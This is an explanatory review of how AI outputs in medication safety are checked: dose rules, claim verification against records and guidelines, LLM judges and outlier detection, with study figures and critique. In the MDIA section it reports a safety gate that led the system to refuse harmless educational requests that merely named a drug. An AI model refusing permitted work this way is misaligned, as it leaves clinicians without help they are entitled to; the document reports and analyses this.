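Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two other language-model systems on 1,200 prescriptions. One was T5, which they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and verified directions. The other was a version of Claude from 2023 or earlier, with up to ten examples in its prompt. Human reviewers counted the suggestions that would have led to a near-miss if a technician had accepted them. T5 produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), and the best Claude set-up produced 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64).

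MEDIC, however, made suggestions for only about 80% of the prescriptions, a figure that Amazon rounded to the nearest 20% for confidentiality. For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made about 58 on the same prescriptions (ratio 0.58, range 0.33 to 0.92) and another 93 on the ones MEDIC declined. The declined prescriptions were roughly a fifth of the total but accounted for about three fifths of T5's errors. T5's confidence scores were misleadingly high, so the pharmacy couldn't have used them to decide when to withhold a suggestion.

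MEDIC's advantage therefore came from its stopping rules. By the same figures, a pharmacy that used those rules to screen prescriptions for T5 would have had fewer errors than with either system alone, though Pais and colleagues did not test that combination. The comparison also leaves out the errors technicians make when they have to type the declined directions without help.

In live use of MEDIC, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous system. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. Near-misses are errors that a pharmacist caught, so the figure does not measure how many errors reached patients. A second function of MEDIC compares the technician's typed directions with the prescriber's. It flagged 95.1% of past near-misses in an offline test but did not match that rate in live use.

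MEDIC checks against the prescriber's text and the catalogue. It has no data about the patient's kidneys, so it would copy "62 mg every 12 hours" unchanged. Its stopping rules are still useful for the first two steps of a dose check, where an AI's output can be as incomplete or inconsistent as a doctor's.

### Facts that rules cannot find

The last row of the enoxaparin table could be wrong. Suppose another hospital gave the woman heparin last month and she developed heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous immune reaction that rules out enoxaparin. If only a scanned discharge letter mentions the reaction, the coded list of reactions is empty and the fixed rule passes the order. A language model could read the letter, but the main dispute about this kind of check is whether the model would then apply the rule correctly.

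Zhu and colleagues compared fixed rules with a hybrid of rules and language models for auditing the prescriptions of 100 inpatients. In the hybrid, a language model splits the audit into separate questions, and fixed code writes the database queries that fetch the relevant rules. Another language-model step compares those rules with the patient's record and writes a report that quotes its sources. A pharmacist with over ten years' experience also reviewed the prescriptions from memory. Each patient had five audit points (indication, dose, contraindications, special populations and interactions), and 37 of the 500 points contained a real problem. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

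| Reviewer | Problems found, of 37 | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 0 | 45.9% | 100% |
| Hospital's fixed rules | 25 | 23 | 67.6% | 52.1% |
| Hybrid system | 26 | 9 | 70.3% | 74.3% |

The hybrid found only one more problem than the fixed rules the hospital had maintained for over 20 years. Its main advantage was that it raised 9 false alarms, compared with 23 for the fixed rules. The hybrid also found most of the problems in the "special populations" category, which includes patients with weak kidneys and frail older people, while the fixed rules found none. Since the two systems' totals are almost equal, the fixed rules probably caught problems in other categories that the hybrid missed.

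Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the facts are recorded. Frailty or kidney impairment often appears in a clinical note or laboratory report and has no database field of its own. This is a fair criticism of the old system, but less so of fixed rules in general, because many hospitals store creatinine results as numbers that a rule can read.

The hybrid was weakest on indications, where only 46% of its flags were correct. Saline (0.9% sodium chloride) caused many of the false alarms. Hospital staff routinely use it to dissolve drugs and flush intravenous lines, but the package insert doesn't list these uses as indications, so the language model flagged it as a drug with no matching illness. An exclusion for saline would solve this problem, but someone would have to write one for each routine practice that the inserts leave out.

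The comparison also favours the hybrid because the same pharmacist used the hybrid's own knowledge base when reviewing the prescriptions again to produce the reference answers. A problem missing from that knowledge base could easily be missing from the answers too, and if the old rules caught it, their correct flag would count as a false alarm.

A second test used more than 1,000 faulty prescriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from package inserts. The hybrid had a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 79% when the relevant rules were retrieved for it. A language model that read the whole insert in one pass had 76% sensitivity and 58% precision, and one that relied only on its training had 52% and 39%. The prescriptions were artificial and came from the same kind of document as the rules, so real ones would probably be harder to check. The comparison still suggests that a language model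 checks an order more accurately if other software first finds the relevant rule.

### Warnings that no longer apply

A model can read a patient's data correctly and still not use it. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with MedPIC-Bench, 467 multiple-choice questions based on published prescribing advice. Of these, 284 describe a single fixed case. The other 183 change a fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, that determines whether a safety rule applies.

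One rule calls for a lower dose of tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. One question describes a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 mL/min and asks which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidney function. The correct answer is "None of the above". The response from Lingshu-32B, a medical language model, mentioned the clearance and identified that answer as correct. It then stated that tramadol can build up in patients with moderate kidney impairment, and gave tramadol as the final answer.

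All 28 models did worse on the changed cases, and average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. Hou and colleagues also scored the changed cases separately by whether the warning should appear or disappear. For each of 89 pairs of linked questions, a model earned credit only if it answered both correctly.

| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Warning applies | Warning no longer applies | Both questions in a pair |
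|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% | 55.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Average of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Of the 28 models, 25 were better at giving a warning than at withdrawing one. A checker with this tendency would raise false alarms. When models wrongly kept a warning, 85.6% of their answers mentioned the changed fact, so the errors usually did not come from overlooking it. Medical training helped only partly. MedGemma-27B scored 18 points higher on the changed cases than Gemma-3-27B, a general model from the same family, but it still identified fewer than a third of the warnings that no longer applied.

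Average accuracy on changed cases also varied by type of rule: 84.5% for pregnancy, 51.5% for kidney and dose thresholds, 39.1% for drug interactions and 30.0% for rules that depend on another illness. Fixed code has an advantage on kidney thresholds because it always compares 52 with 30 correctly if the record holds the right number.

MedPIC-Bench may overstate the problem for a working check. The models answered without the text of the rule, which a working check would normally supply, so some may not have known that the tramadol threshold was 30. The answer format may also have lowered their scores, since "None of the above" is often correct once a warning no longer applies. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bedi and colleagues in which models became less accurate on exam questions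 when that option was made the correct answer, in one case falling from 85% to 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also slightly better at withdrawing warnings than at giving them, so the bias may shrink as models improve. But even this model got both questions right in fewer than half of the pairs.

### Medication reviews on NHS patients

Normand and colleagues looked for similar errors in real patients. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the coded health records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find medication problems and propose what to do about them. The model had no guideline or drug reference to consult. An expert clinician in medication safety then graded its findings for 277 patients.

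The model flagged every patient who had a problem (sensitivity 100%, lower confidence limit 98.2%) and raised no flag in 83.1% of the patients without one. However, a flag counted as correct even if the model named the wrong problem. It identified all the problems and proposed the right response in only 46.9% of patients. A pharmacist who received its flags would often be right to open the record but would then look for the wrong problem or find a proposed change that didn't suit the patient.

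Normand and colleagues traced 178 failures in 148 patients to five causes. Mistakes about the patient's circumstances or the way care works outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. The model was sometimes too confident about uncertain information and sometimes applied standard guidance without adjusting it to the patient. In an invented example of the second problem, the model accurately quotes a correct guideline and advises starting a drug to prevent heart attacks ten years from now, but the advice is wrong because the patient has only weeks to live.

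The records contained only codes, so the study does not test the main argument for language models, which is that they can read free text. Some of the missing context may have been in notes that the model was not given. The clinician who graded the model's findings had only the same coded records, and seeing the findings first could have influenced the grades. The sample was also not typical of the population, because a third of the patients were selected for meeting at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing, while only about 4% of a larger group of 200,000 met one. The sensitivity and specificity therefore cannot be assumed to hold in everyday practice.

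Together, the study and MedPIC-Bench are strong evidence against letting a language model decide alone whether a rule applies. Fixed rules, by contrast, apply a threshold reliably but cannot use a fact that nobody has entered into a field.

### Dividing the work

One way to combine them is to have a language model find the facts and fixed code apply the rules, as MedDEx does. In the enoxaparin case, the model would search the discharge letter, return "heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, last month" and quote the sentence that supports it. Code would then check that fact against the list of contraindications and hold the order. The model could still misread the letter, but the pharmacist can compare the quotation with the original in seconds.

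A Malaysian study of vancomycin shows what can happen when the model does more of the work. The antibiotic treats resistant bacterial infections, but it can damage the kidneys. *Impact of pharmacist intervention on therapeutic drug monitoring of vancomycin* explains that guidelines therefore recommend measuring the drug in the patient's blood and adjusting the dose, and that the sample must be timed accurately for the result to be reliable. The level is high soon after a dose and falls until the next one, so a measurement is of little use unless the time of the sample is known.

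A study summarised by Apolitical, an online network for public servants, tested a system called TDM-AID on 30 past cases from Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah. Fixed code calculated how each patient's body handled the drug, and a language model, GPT-4o, interpreted the results and wrote the advice. Two pharmacists scored the output against the original consultations. The calculations were correct in every case. The median score was 83% for clinical judgement and main recommendations but 58% for predictions of future drug levels. Advice on when to take the next blood sample scored zero in all 30 cases because the system never gave any.

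In five of the 30 cases (17%), the system proposed a dose above a preset safety threshold. Exact arithmetic earlier in the process did not prevent this, because the language model wrote the final advice and nothing then checked it against a fixed limit. An absolute limit on the finished order would have stopped all five doses. A rule like MEDIC's test for a missing frequency could also have held back every report without a sampling time. Neither rule could have supplied the right dose or time, so a pharmacist would still have had to work them out. Because the 30 cases came from one hospital and newer models have overtaken the one used, the percentages matter less than where the errors occurred.

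### How widely a rule should apply

A sound rule can still do harm if it is applied to the wrong outputs. The company TietAI encountered this problem with MDIA, a system of several language-model agents that answers clinicians' questions. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a safety gate that checks for a short list of dangerous combinations of drug and patient condition. One is loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for a patient with a fever, because the fever may point to an infection that makes the drug unsafe. Depending on the danger, the gate refuses the request or adds a warning. It runs inside the system while the answer is being prepared, rather than as a separate check, but it raises the same question of which outputs a rule should apply to.

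At first, the gate ran only on writing tasks. When the developers extended it to every type of request, the system's overall score on 50 questions from HealthBench Professional fell by 13.8 points out of 100. The system had begun to refuse harmless educational requests that merely mentioned a drug. Cruz and Rey-Blanco give the example of a clinician who wants talking points for a colleague who believes that vaccines cause autism. They then restricted the gate to text that would direct a patient's treatment, such as a translated prescription or a discharge leaflet. On the full set of 525 questions, they credit the gate with a gain of 2.2 points overall and 5.0 points on questions designed to provoke unsafe answers.

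These numbers are uncertain. A score on 50 questions varies by about 7 points by chance, and a score on 525 by about 2, so the overall gain could be noise. In the same project, another change appeared to add 3.4 points on 50 questions and then lost 2.5 on all 525. The company was also testing its own product. The refusals are still a believable side effect, because a question can name a drug when nobody is about to prescribe it.

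The enoxaparin rule needs the same kind of limit. If a student asks the AI for the standard dose in healthy adults, "1 mg/kg every 12 hours" is a correct answer, and holding it would be a false alarm. The first step of the check must therefore establish whether the output is a recommendation, as well as which drug and dose it contains.

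## Checking written claims against guidelines and the patient's record

Much of what a language model writes for clinicians, such as an explanation of a guideline, a summary of a hospital stay or the reasons for a diagnosis, contains no order, so a dose rule has nothing to check. Developers usually check this text by claim verification, in which software splits the text into single statements, looks up evidence for each one and judges whether that evidence supports the statement.

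### From an answer to a list of claims

Suppose the 78-year-old woman's doctor asks the AI whether her enoxaparin dose is right, and the AI answers: "She has a clot in a deep vein of her leg and no history of bleeding. Her creatinine clearance is 52 mL/min. The US label lowers the dose only below 15 mL/min, so 62 mg every 12 hours is appropriate."

A language model first breaks the answer into statements that each contain one fact, a step that *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls fact decomposition. It replaces "she" with "the patient" so that each statement makes sense alone. The software then sorts the statements into claims about the patient, which must agree with her record, and claims about medicine, which must agree with a guideline or drug label. For each claim, it retrieves the passages closest in meaning from the right source. A judge, often another language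 model, compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed.

| Claim | About | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has a clot in a deep vein of the leg | Patient | Scan report | Supported |
| The patient has no history of bleeding | Patient | No mention in the record | Not addressed |
| The patient's creatinine clearance is 52 mL/min | Patient | This morning's result is 25 | Contradicted |
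| The US label lowers the dose only below 15 mL/min | Medicine | The label lowers it below 30 | Contradicted |
| 62 mg every 12 hours is right for the patient | Both | Label and laboratory result together | Contradicted |

The software then has to act on the verdicts. Deleting the two false reasons would leave the wrong dose in place with no explanation. Correcting only the clearance would leave the dose looking justified, because 25 is still above the false limit of 15. A rewrite has to change the clearance, the limit and the dose together, so holding the output back is safer here. The record doesn't mention bleeding, but the doctor may have asked the patient about it this morning, so annotating that claim with a note such as "not found in the record" seems fairer than deleting it.

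Splitting a text into separate claims can create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-written summary that listed several tests in one sentence, followed by everything they had ruled out. One of the extracted claims was that an ultrasound scan of the heart showed no infection around the eyes. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem, but a single verdict can't describe a sentence that is only half right. Doctors' own notes are also full of fragments and instructions. When such notes were split into sentences, 19.8% of the sentences made no checkable statement, compared with 0.4% of the claims that a language model extracted from the same text.

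### VeriFact and the patient's record

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, checks claims about the patient. They tested it on the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, using the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised data from a Boston hospital. Each record already included a doctor's account of the stay, and the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, write another from the patient's notes. They split the accounts into sentences and, separately, into single-fact claims, which gave 13,290 statements. The current version of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements.

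Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each statement after searching the patient's notes. They could choose "supported", "not supported" (which included partly supported) or "not addressed", and the majority label became the reference. All three disagreed on 478 statements. Two more clinicians labelled those, and another helped settle the remaining ties. The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours.

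VeriFact splits the patient's notes into facts, as it does the text under test. For each claim it retrieves up to 50 of these facts, and Llama 3.1 70B gives a verdict with a reason. On the AI-written accounts, the best set-ups matched the reference label for 88.8% of single-fact claims and 92.7% of sentences. Clinicians who labelled the same statements agreed with each other 88.5% of the time on claims and 84.7% on sentences. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 93.2%, for the version of the study published in NEJM AI.

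Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. Their results don't support this for single-fact claims, because VeriFact was compared with a majority label, which is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. Suppose there are only two labels, each clinician is right 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree in 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of cases, which is close to the observed agreement rate. But either of them would match the majority of three others about 93% of the time, more often than VeriFact did. For whole sentences, the same calculation gives a clinician about 90%, so VeriFact may be ahead there.

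A hospital can also learn little about wrong claims from the agreement rates, because most claims in the AI-written accounts were supported. For the single-fact claims that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Three clinicians who split two to one score 33% on this measure, so all three can rarely have agreed that a claim was wrong. In one AI-written account, the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube was worsening septic shock, but in the notes it was a medical procedure. VeriFact rejected the claim, but a clinician could reasonably call it imprecise, since the patient did have septic shock.

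With the best search method, agreement on single-fact claims rose from 70.9% when the judge received five retrieved facts to 88.8% when it received 50, and it had not levelled off. Searching only the current hospital stay instead of the whole record lowered the top figure to 83.6%. The order of the evidence can also change a verdict. One claim was that a patient was confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. When VeriFact listed seven facts from the notes by relevance, it judged the claim "not supported", because doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection. When it listed the same seven by date, it judged the claim "supported", based on a nurse's note that he had taken the Ambien. The ordering made little difference across the whole dataset, but a doctor who reads one verdict doesn't know whether a different order would have changed it.

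VeriFact assumes the patient's record is correct. If a doctor entered a wrong diagnosis years ago and others copied it forward, a new summary that repeats it will pass. Patients new to the hospital have few notes, so most claims about them will be labeled "not addressed". VeriFact also can't find omissions. It did worse on the doctors' own accounts, which contained facts from the bedside and from wards whose notes are not in MIMIC-III. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, agreement on single-fact claims from these accounts was 79.2%. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline when a doctor edits an AI draft and adds such facts.

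### Cardiology claims audited by hand

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how often a checker is right when it flags a claim about medicine. They assembled 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines. 100 were about patients from published case reports, and 60 asked for facts such as thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split each answer into claims and checked the claims about medicine against five retrieved guideline passages. It did not check claims about the patient.

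The researchers ran each of four search set-ups three times, producing 1,920 checked answers. On the first pass the checker rejected 606 claims, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand.

| Search set-up | Claims flagged | Real errors | Precision | Distinct errors caught in three runs, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages (such as a whole table) | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages (such as one recommendation) | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
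| Small passages, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages, right guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Only 284 of the 606 flags were correct. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline. Another 50 claims were correct according to an outside source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. A hospital would probably want a flag on advice from an older version. Counting those 37 flags as correct raises the overall precision from 47% to 53%, which is still low. Limiting the search to the right section worked best, but the software knew the section only because the researchers had written each question from it. A doctor's question often comes without that information.

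The same error often appeared in several runs and set-ups, so the 284 correct flags represented 59 distinct errors. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Eight gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. The remaining six cited a guideline for something it does not contain. Most of the errors were therefore small changes to real guidance that a doctor in a hurry could easily miss.

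A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 errors, depending on the set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Only about one in eight of the caught errors was flagged by all three runs, and more than half were flagged by just one. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the check three times where recall matters, since a run costs less than two US cents per question. Their description suggests that each run began with a newly written answer. If so, some of the errors a run "missed" were not in its text, and the gain from extra runs may be smaller than it looks. A hospital that wants to check one finished answer would have to repeat the checking alone, and the study doesn't show how much that would add.

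Pooling runs also increases the number of false alarms. Across all runs and set-ups, the checker flagged 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were wrong, a precision of 37%. Keeping only the claims flagged by at least three of the four set-ups raised precision to 50.7% but caught only 64.4% of the errors.

### Low recall and a 3.2% miss rate

The recall figures rest on errors that the checker flagged at least once, so they leave out any error that every run missed. To estimate how many errors got through, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The researchers had first asked GPT-5.4 to judge 300 accepted claims again. It agreed with 289 and disputed 11. The doctor reviewed 89 of the agreed claims and found two wrong, then reviewed all 11 disputed ones and found three wrong. Weighting each group by its size gives

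(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%,

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Masimov and colleagues call this the miss rate. It is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which is quite different from the share of wrong claims that the checker accepts.

The two can differ. For example, suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and the checker flags 40, 20 of which are false.

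| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Accepted | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The checker missed 30 of the 50 false claims, so its recall is 40%. Yet only 30 of the 960 claims it accepted, or 3.1%, are false, because most claims were true to begin with. If it had accepted every claim, 5% of the accepted claims would have been false.

The audit's numbers fit this pattern. The checker caught 284 errors, and a miss rate of 3.2% among the 14,274 claims it accepted means it missed about 452 more. That implies a recall of about 39%, which agrees well with the single-run figures, although given the interval around the miss rate, recall could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

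For doctors, the error rate per answer is more useful than the rate per claim. The checked answers contained about seven accepted claims each. If 3.2% of those claims are wrong and the errors are independent, roughly one answer in five contains at least one error that the checker accepted. Based on the confidence interval, the share could be anywhere from one in twenty to two in five. The errors that the doctor found were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Some might not affect treatment, but the study did not measure harm.

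### Errors introduced by correction

Masimov and colleagues also had the software correct the claims it flagged. GPT-5.4 received the rejected claims with the checker's reasons and rewrote the answer to fix them. GPT-4.1-mini then split the new version into claims and checked them. The loop ran up to three times and stopped early if the checker rejected no claims.

Of the 59 distinct errors, 38 were properly corrected and eight became weaker statements that were easier to defend. The rest remained, became new errors or had mixed results. The loop did the most damage to claims that were already correct. The checker wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims, and the writer model could only act on those flags by changing something true. In 15 of those cases, the rewrite turned a correct statement into a wrong one.

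After the last round, the checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. The researchers judged 49 of them to be real errors, including 17 (35%) that the correction step had introduced. The other 27 rejected claims were correct.

Masimov and colleagues found that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error that the checker was still rejecting at the end. This excludes errors the checker had accepted, which appeared in one answer in five. They describe the result as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude from 284, but 284 is the number of claims with errors, not answers. Counted in claims, errors fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49. When about half the flags are false, showing the doctor the original sentence beside the guideline passage seems safer than an automatic rewrite, because the doctor can dismiss a false alarm.

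The audit depends heavily on one internist, who is also one of its authors. She was the only doctor who confirmed the suspected errors and did the blind review. According to the published account, she confirmed the claims that the researchers had provisionally labelled as real errors, but the account doesn't describe a similar review of the flags they had attributed to checker mistakes. If some of those flags were correct, the true precision is higher than 45% to 51%. All the models that wrote or checked answers came from OpenAI, and the questions cover four guidelines in one specialty. GPT-5.4 wrote its answers without a guideline to consult. A system that could consult one would probably make fewer errors, so a smaller share of the same checker's flags would be correct.

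### Other ways to judge a claim

Both VeriFact and the cardiology system use a language model as judge. The model can read free text and handle different wordings, but its verdicts are unreliable near thresholds, much as language models were when they applied drug rules. A second model can help sort the flags. GPT-5.4 re-judged all 606 flagged claims in the cardiology audit and rejected 383 of them, including 234 of the 284 real errors. Acting only when both models reject a claim would have raised precision from 47% to 61% but missed 50 of the real errors. On flagged and accepted claims together, the two models agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.505). Two models can also make the same mistake, as GPT-5.4 rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the first model had wrongly flagged.

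Among accepted claims, 27% of those that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. A reviewer with little time would therefore do well to start with the disputed claims, although there were only 11 of them in this sample.

Developers can also use several judges and a majority vote. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians list the key facts that a discharge summary should contain, and several language models vote on whether the summary includes each one. The vote agreed closely with a panel of seven physicians (a kappa of 0.81). This method can find omissions, but clinicians have to write the list first, so it suits testing a system better than checking every summary. Other judges score a whole document. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a judge by Croxford and colleagues that took 22 seconds per summary,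 while physicians took about ten minutes. Its scores were close to the physicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect). But a good score for the whole summary doesn't show the doctor which sentence is wrong.

An entailment classifier is a smaller model trained only to classify whether a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. It costs little to run, works on a hospital's own computers and gives the same result each time, but its accuracy on medical text can be poor. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier by Košprdić and colleagues that was correct about half the time on health claims, while GPT-4 models did better.

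Repeated sampling needs no guideline or record. The software asks the AI the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. Comparing the words alone would mislead, since "below 30" and "under 30 mL/min" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning, usually by testing whether each one implies the other. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

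semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Suppose the software queries the AI ten times for the creatinine clearance below which the enoxaparin dose should be lowered, according to the label. If all ten answers are 30, the entropy is 0. If seven are 30 and three are 15, it is about 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the AI's answer is a guess, and the software can hold it back.

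A low value shows only that the AI is consistent. A model that learned an old threshold in training will repeat it every time and score 0. Zeba and colleagues raise a similar objection to Fact-SelfCheck, a sampling method by Sawczyn and colleagues, because agreement between outputs doesn't tie a claim to any source. Sampling might have caught any of the cardiology errors that appeared in only one of three answers to the same question, but Masimov and colleagues did not test it. The method is most useful to a hospital when no reference covers the question. It also requires running the AI many times, which a commercial vendor may not allow.

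### Matching claims to structured data

Symbolic matching compares a claim with stored data by fixed rules. Zeba and colleagues built a symbolic checker that splits both the summary and the patient's record into single statements. It checks negation, logical implication, dates and numbers, and also measures how similar two statements are. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, it had a precision of 89% and a recall of 82%. These figures are not comparable with those from the cardiology audit. They may largely reflect how well the checker confirms true statements, which is easier than finding the few false ones.

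Matching is simplest when the AI writes from structured data. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from a hospital in Taiwan. The system estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year, and fixed code extracts the laboratory values and works out whether each one is rising, stable or improving. Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, then writes a report with advice from the American Diabetes Association's guideline. Four rule-based checks compare the report with the risk score, the values, the trends and the citations. In their example, the researchers altered a report to state that a patient's fasting glucose was rising. The check found "stable" in the stored data and showed the two side by side.

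A fifth check uses the language model to assess whether the retrieved guideline passage supports each recommendation. All five checks annotate the report without changing or blocking it, and the doctor accepts or overrides each finding.

| Check | Planted errors caught | False alarms on clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| Four rule-based checks together | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Language-model check of guideline support | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

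Each rule-based check was tested on only three planted errors, and even detecting 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 74%. The researchers designed the errors themselves, and they state that the test does not establish reliability in real care. The rule-based checks are still likely to do well on errors of this kind, because comparing a stated 6.1 with a stored 6.1 takes no judgement. They can't verify that the stored risk score is correct.

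The language model missed four of the 20 errors. For three of those, its verdict was "uncertain", which the software counted as a pass. Counting "uncertain" as a flag would have caught 19 of the 20 errors, possibly with more false alarms. The verdicts were identical in three repeated runs, so running this check again would have added nothing, unlike in the cardiology study. Shueh and colleagues used the model's least random setting, which makes its verdicts repeatable but no more accurate.

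### Guidance that doesn't fit the patient

Advice can be wrong even when its claims about the patient and about medicine are both true. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and cites guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. The patient's LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, but that guidance excludes people above 190. Separately checking the cholesterol value against the record and the quoted recommendation against the guideline would find no error. A statin may still be right for this patient, but the answer needs a different source to justify it.

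MedGuard is a family of language models trained to look for such mismatches, along with wrong calculations, misread test results and breaches of medical ethics or regulations. It reads a whole answer with its context and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason. "Unsafe" covers proven violations and cases where missing or conflicting information leaves a serious safety concern open. DIASENTINEL treats "uncertain" in the opposite way. MedGuard's approach should catch more errors, but it could flag many sound answers when records are incomplete.

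The developers tested MedGuard on their own benchmark of 11 sets of cases. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, was 82.3% for the smallest model, 82.4% for the middle one and 87.4% for the largest. The smallest model, using a search tool, averaged 73.9% accuracy on two other tests of medical hallucination.

Precision would be lower on a ward, where unsafe answers are probably much rarer than in the test set. If half the test cases were unsafe and the largest model had a precision and recall of 87.4% each, only about one flag in eight would be correct in a hospital where 2% of AI answers were unsafe. The reasons MedGuard attaches to its flags could let a doctor dismiss a false one quickly, if they identify the relevant sentence and source.

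## Comparing a recommendation with how similar patients were treated

Dose rules and claim checks need a written text that covers the case. Many ward decisions have no such text, or have one that nobody has turned into rules. For these decisions, software can compare a recommendation with the hospital's years of treatment records. It looks up how doctors treated earlier patients in a similar condition and flags the recommendation if they rarely or never chose it.

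Statisticians call an unusual value an outlier. Here an outlier is an action that is rare among patients who resemble the present one, even if it is common in the hospital as a whole. Insulin is an ordinary drug, but an order for it is an outlier in a patient with no diabetes and a normal blood sugar. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, express this as a score,

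anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient),

where P(action | patient) is the estimated probability that doctors would take the action for a patient in this condition. The check flags the action if the score is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.95, for example, flags anything with an estimated probability below 5%. The method's name is conditional outlier detection, because the probability depends on the patient's condition.

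### Counting similar patients

The AI proposed 62 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours for the 78-year-old woman with a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min. To compare this with past treatment, the software first needs to define which doses count as the same. Very few past patients probably received exactly 62 mg, so it groups doses by body weight and interval, and searches for patients who received about 1 mg/kg every 12 hours. It also needs to define which patients count as similar. The counts in this table are invented.

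| Past patients who match her on | Patients | Received about 1 mg/kg every 12 hours | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in a deep leg vein | 6,000 | 4,200 | 70% | 69% to 71% |
| The same, with a clearance of 15 to 29 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| The same, with similar age and weight | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13% |
| The same, also taking ibuprofen | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 37% |

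In the first row her order looks ordinary, because most patients with such a clot have healthy kidneys. When the software accounts for kidney function, the share falls to 2% and the check flags the order, without anyone having to write a rule about enoxaparin. The method finds the error only because doctors at this imaginary hospital usually followed the label.

Matching patients more closely leaves fewer of them and makes the estimate less certain. With 400 patients, even the upper end of the interval is below the 5% threshold. With eight, the upper end is 37%, so the twice-daily dose could be fairly common for such patients even though none of these eight received it. Yet a raw share of 0% gives the highest possible anomaly score. One simple correction adds two imaginary patients to each group, one who received the action and one who did not. This changes 0 out of 8 to 1 out of 10, or 10%,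 which the check would not flag, and 8 out of 400 to 9 out of 402, or 2.2%, which it still would. A hospital could also set a minimum number of matches and have the check report "too few similar patients" below it, because a pass would be misleading.

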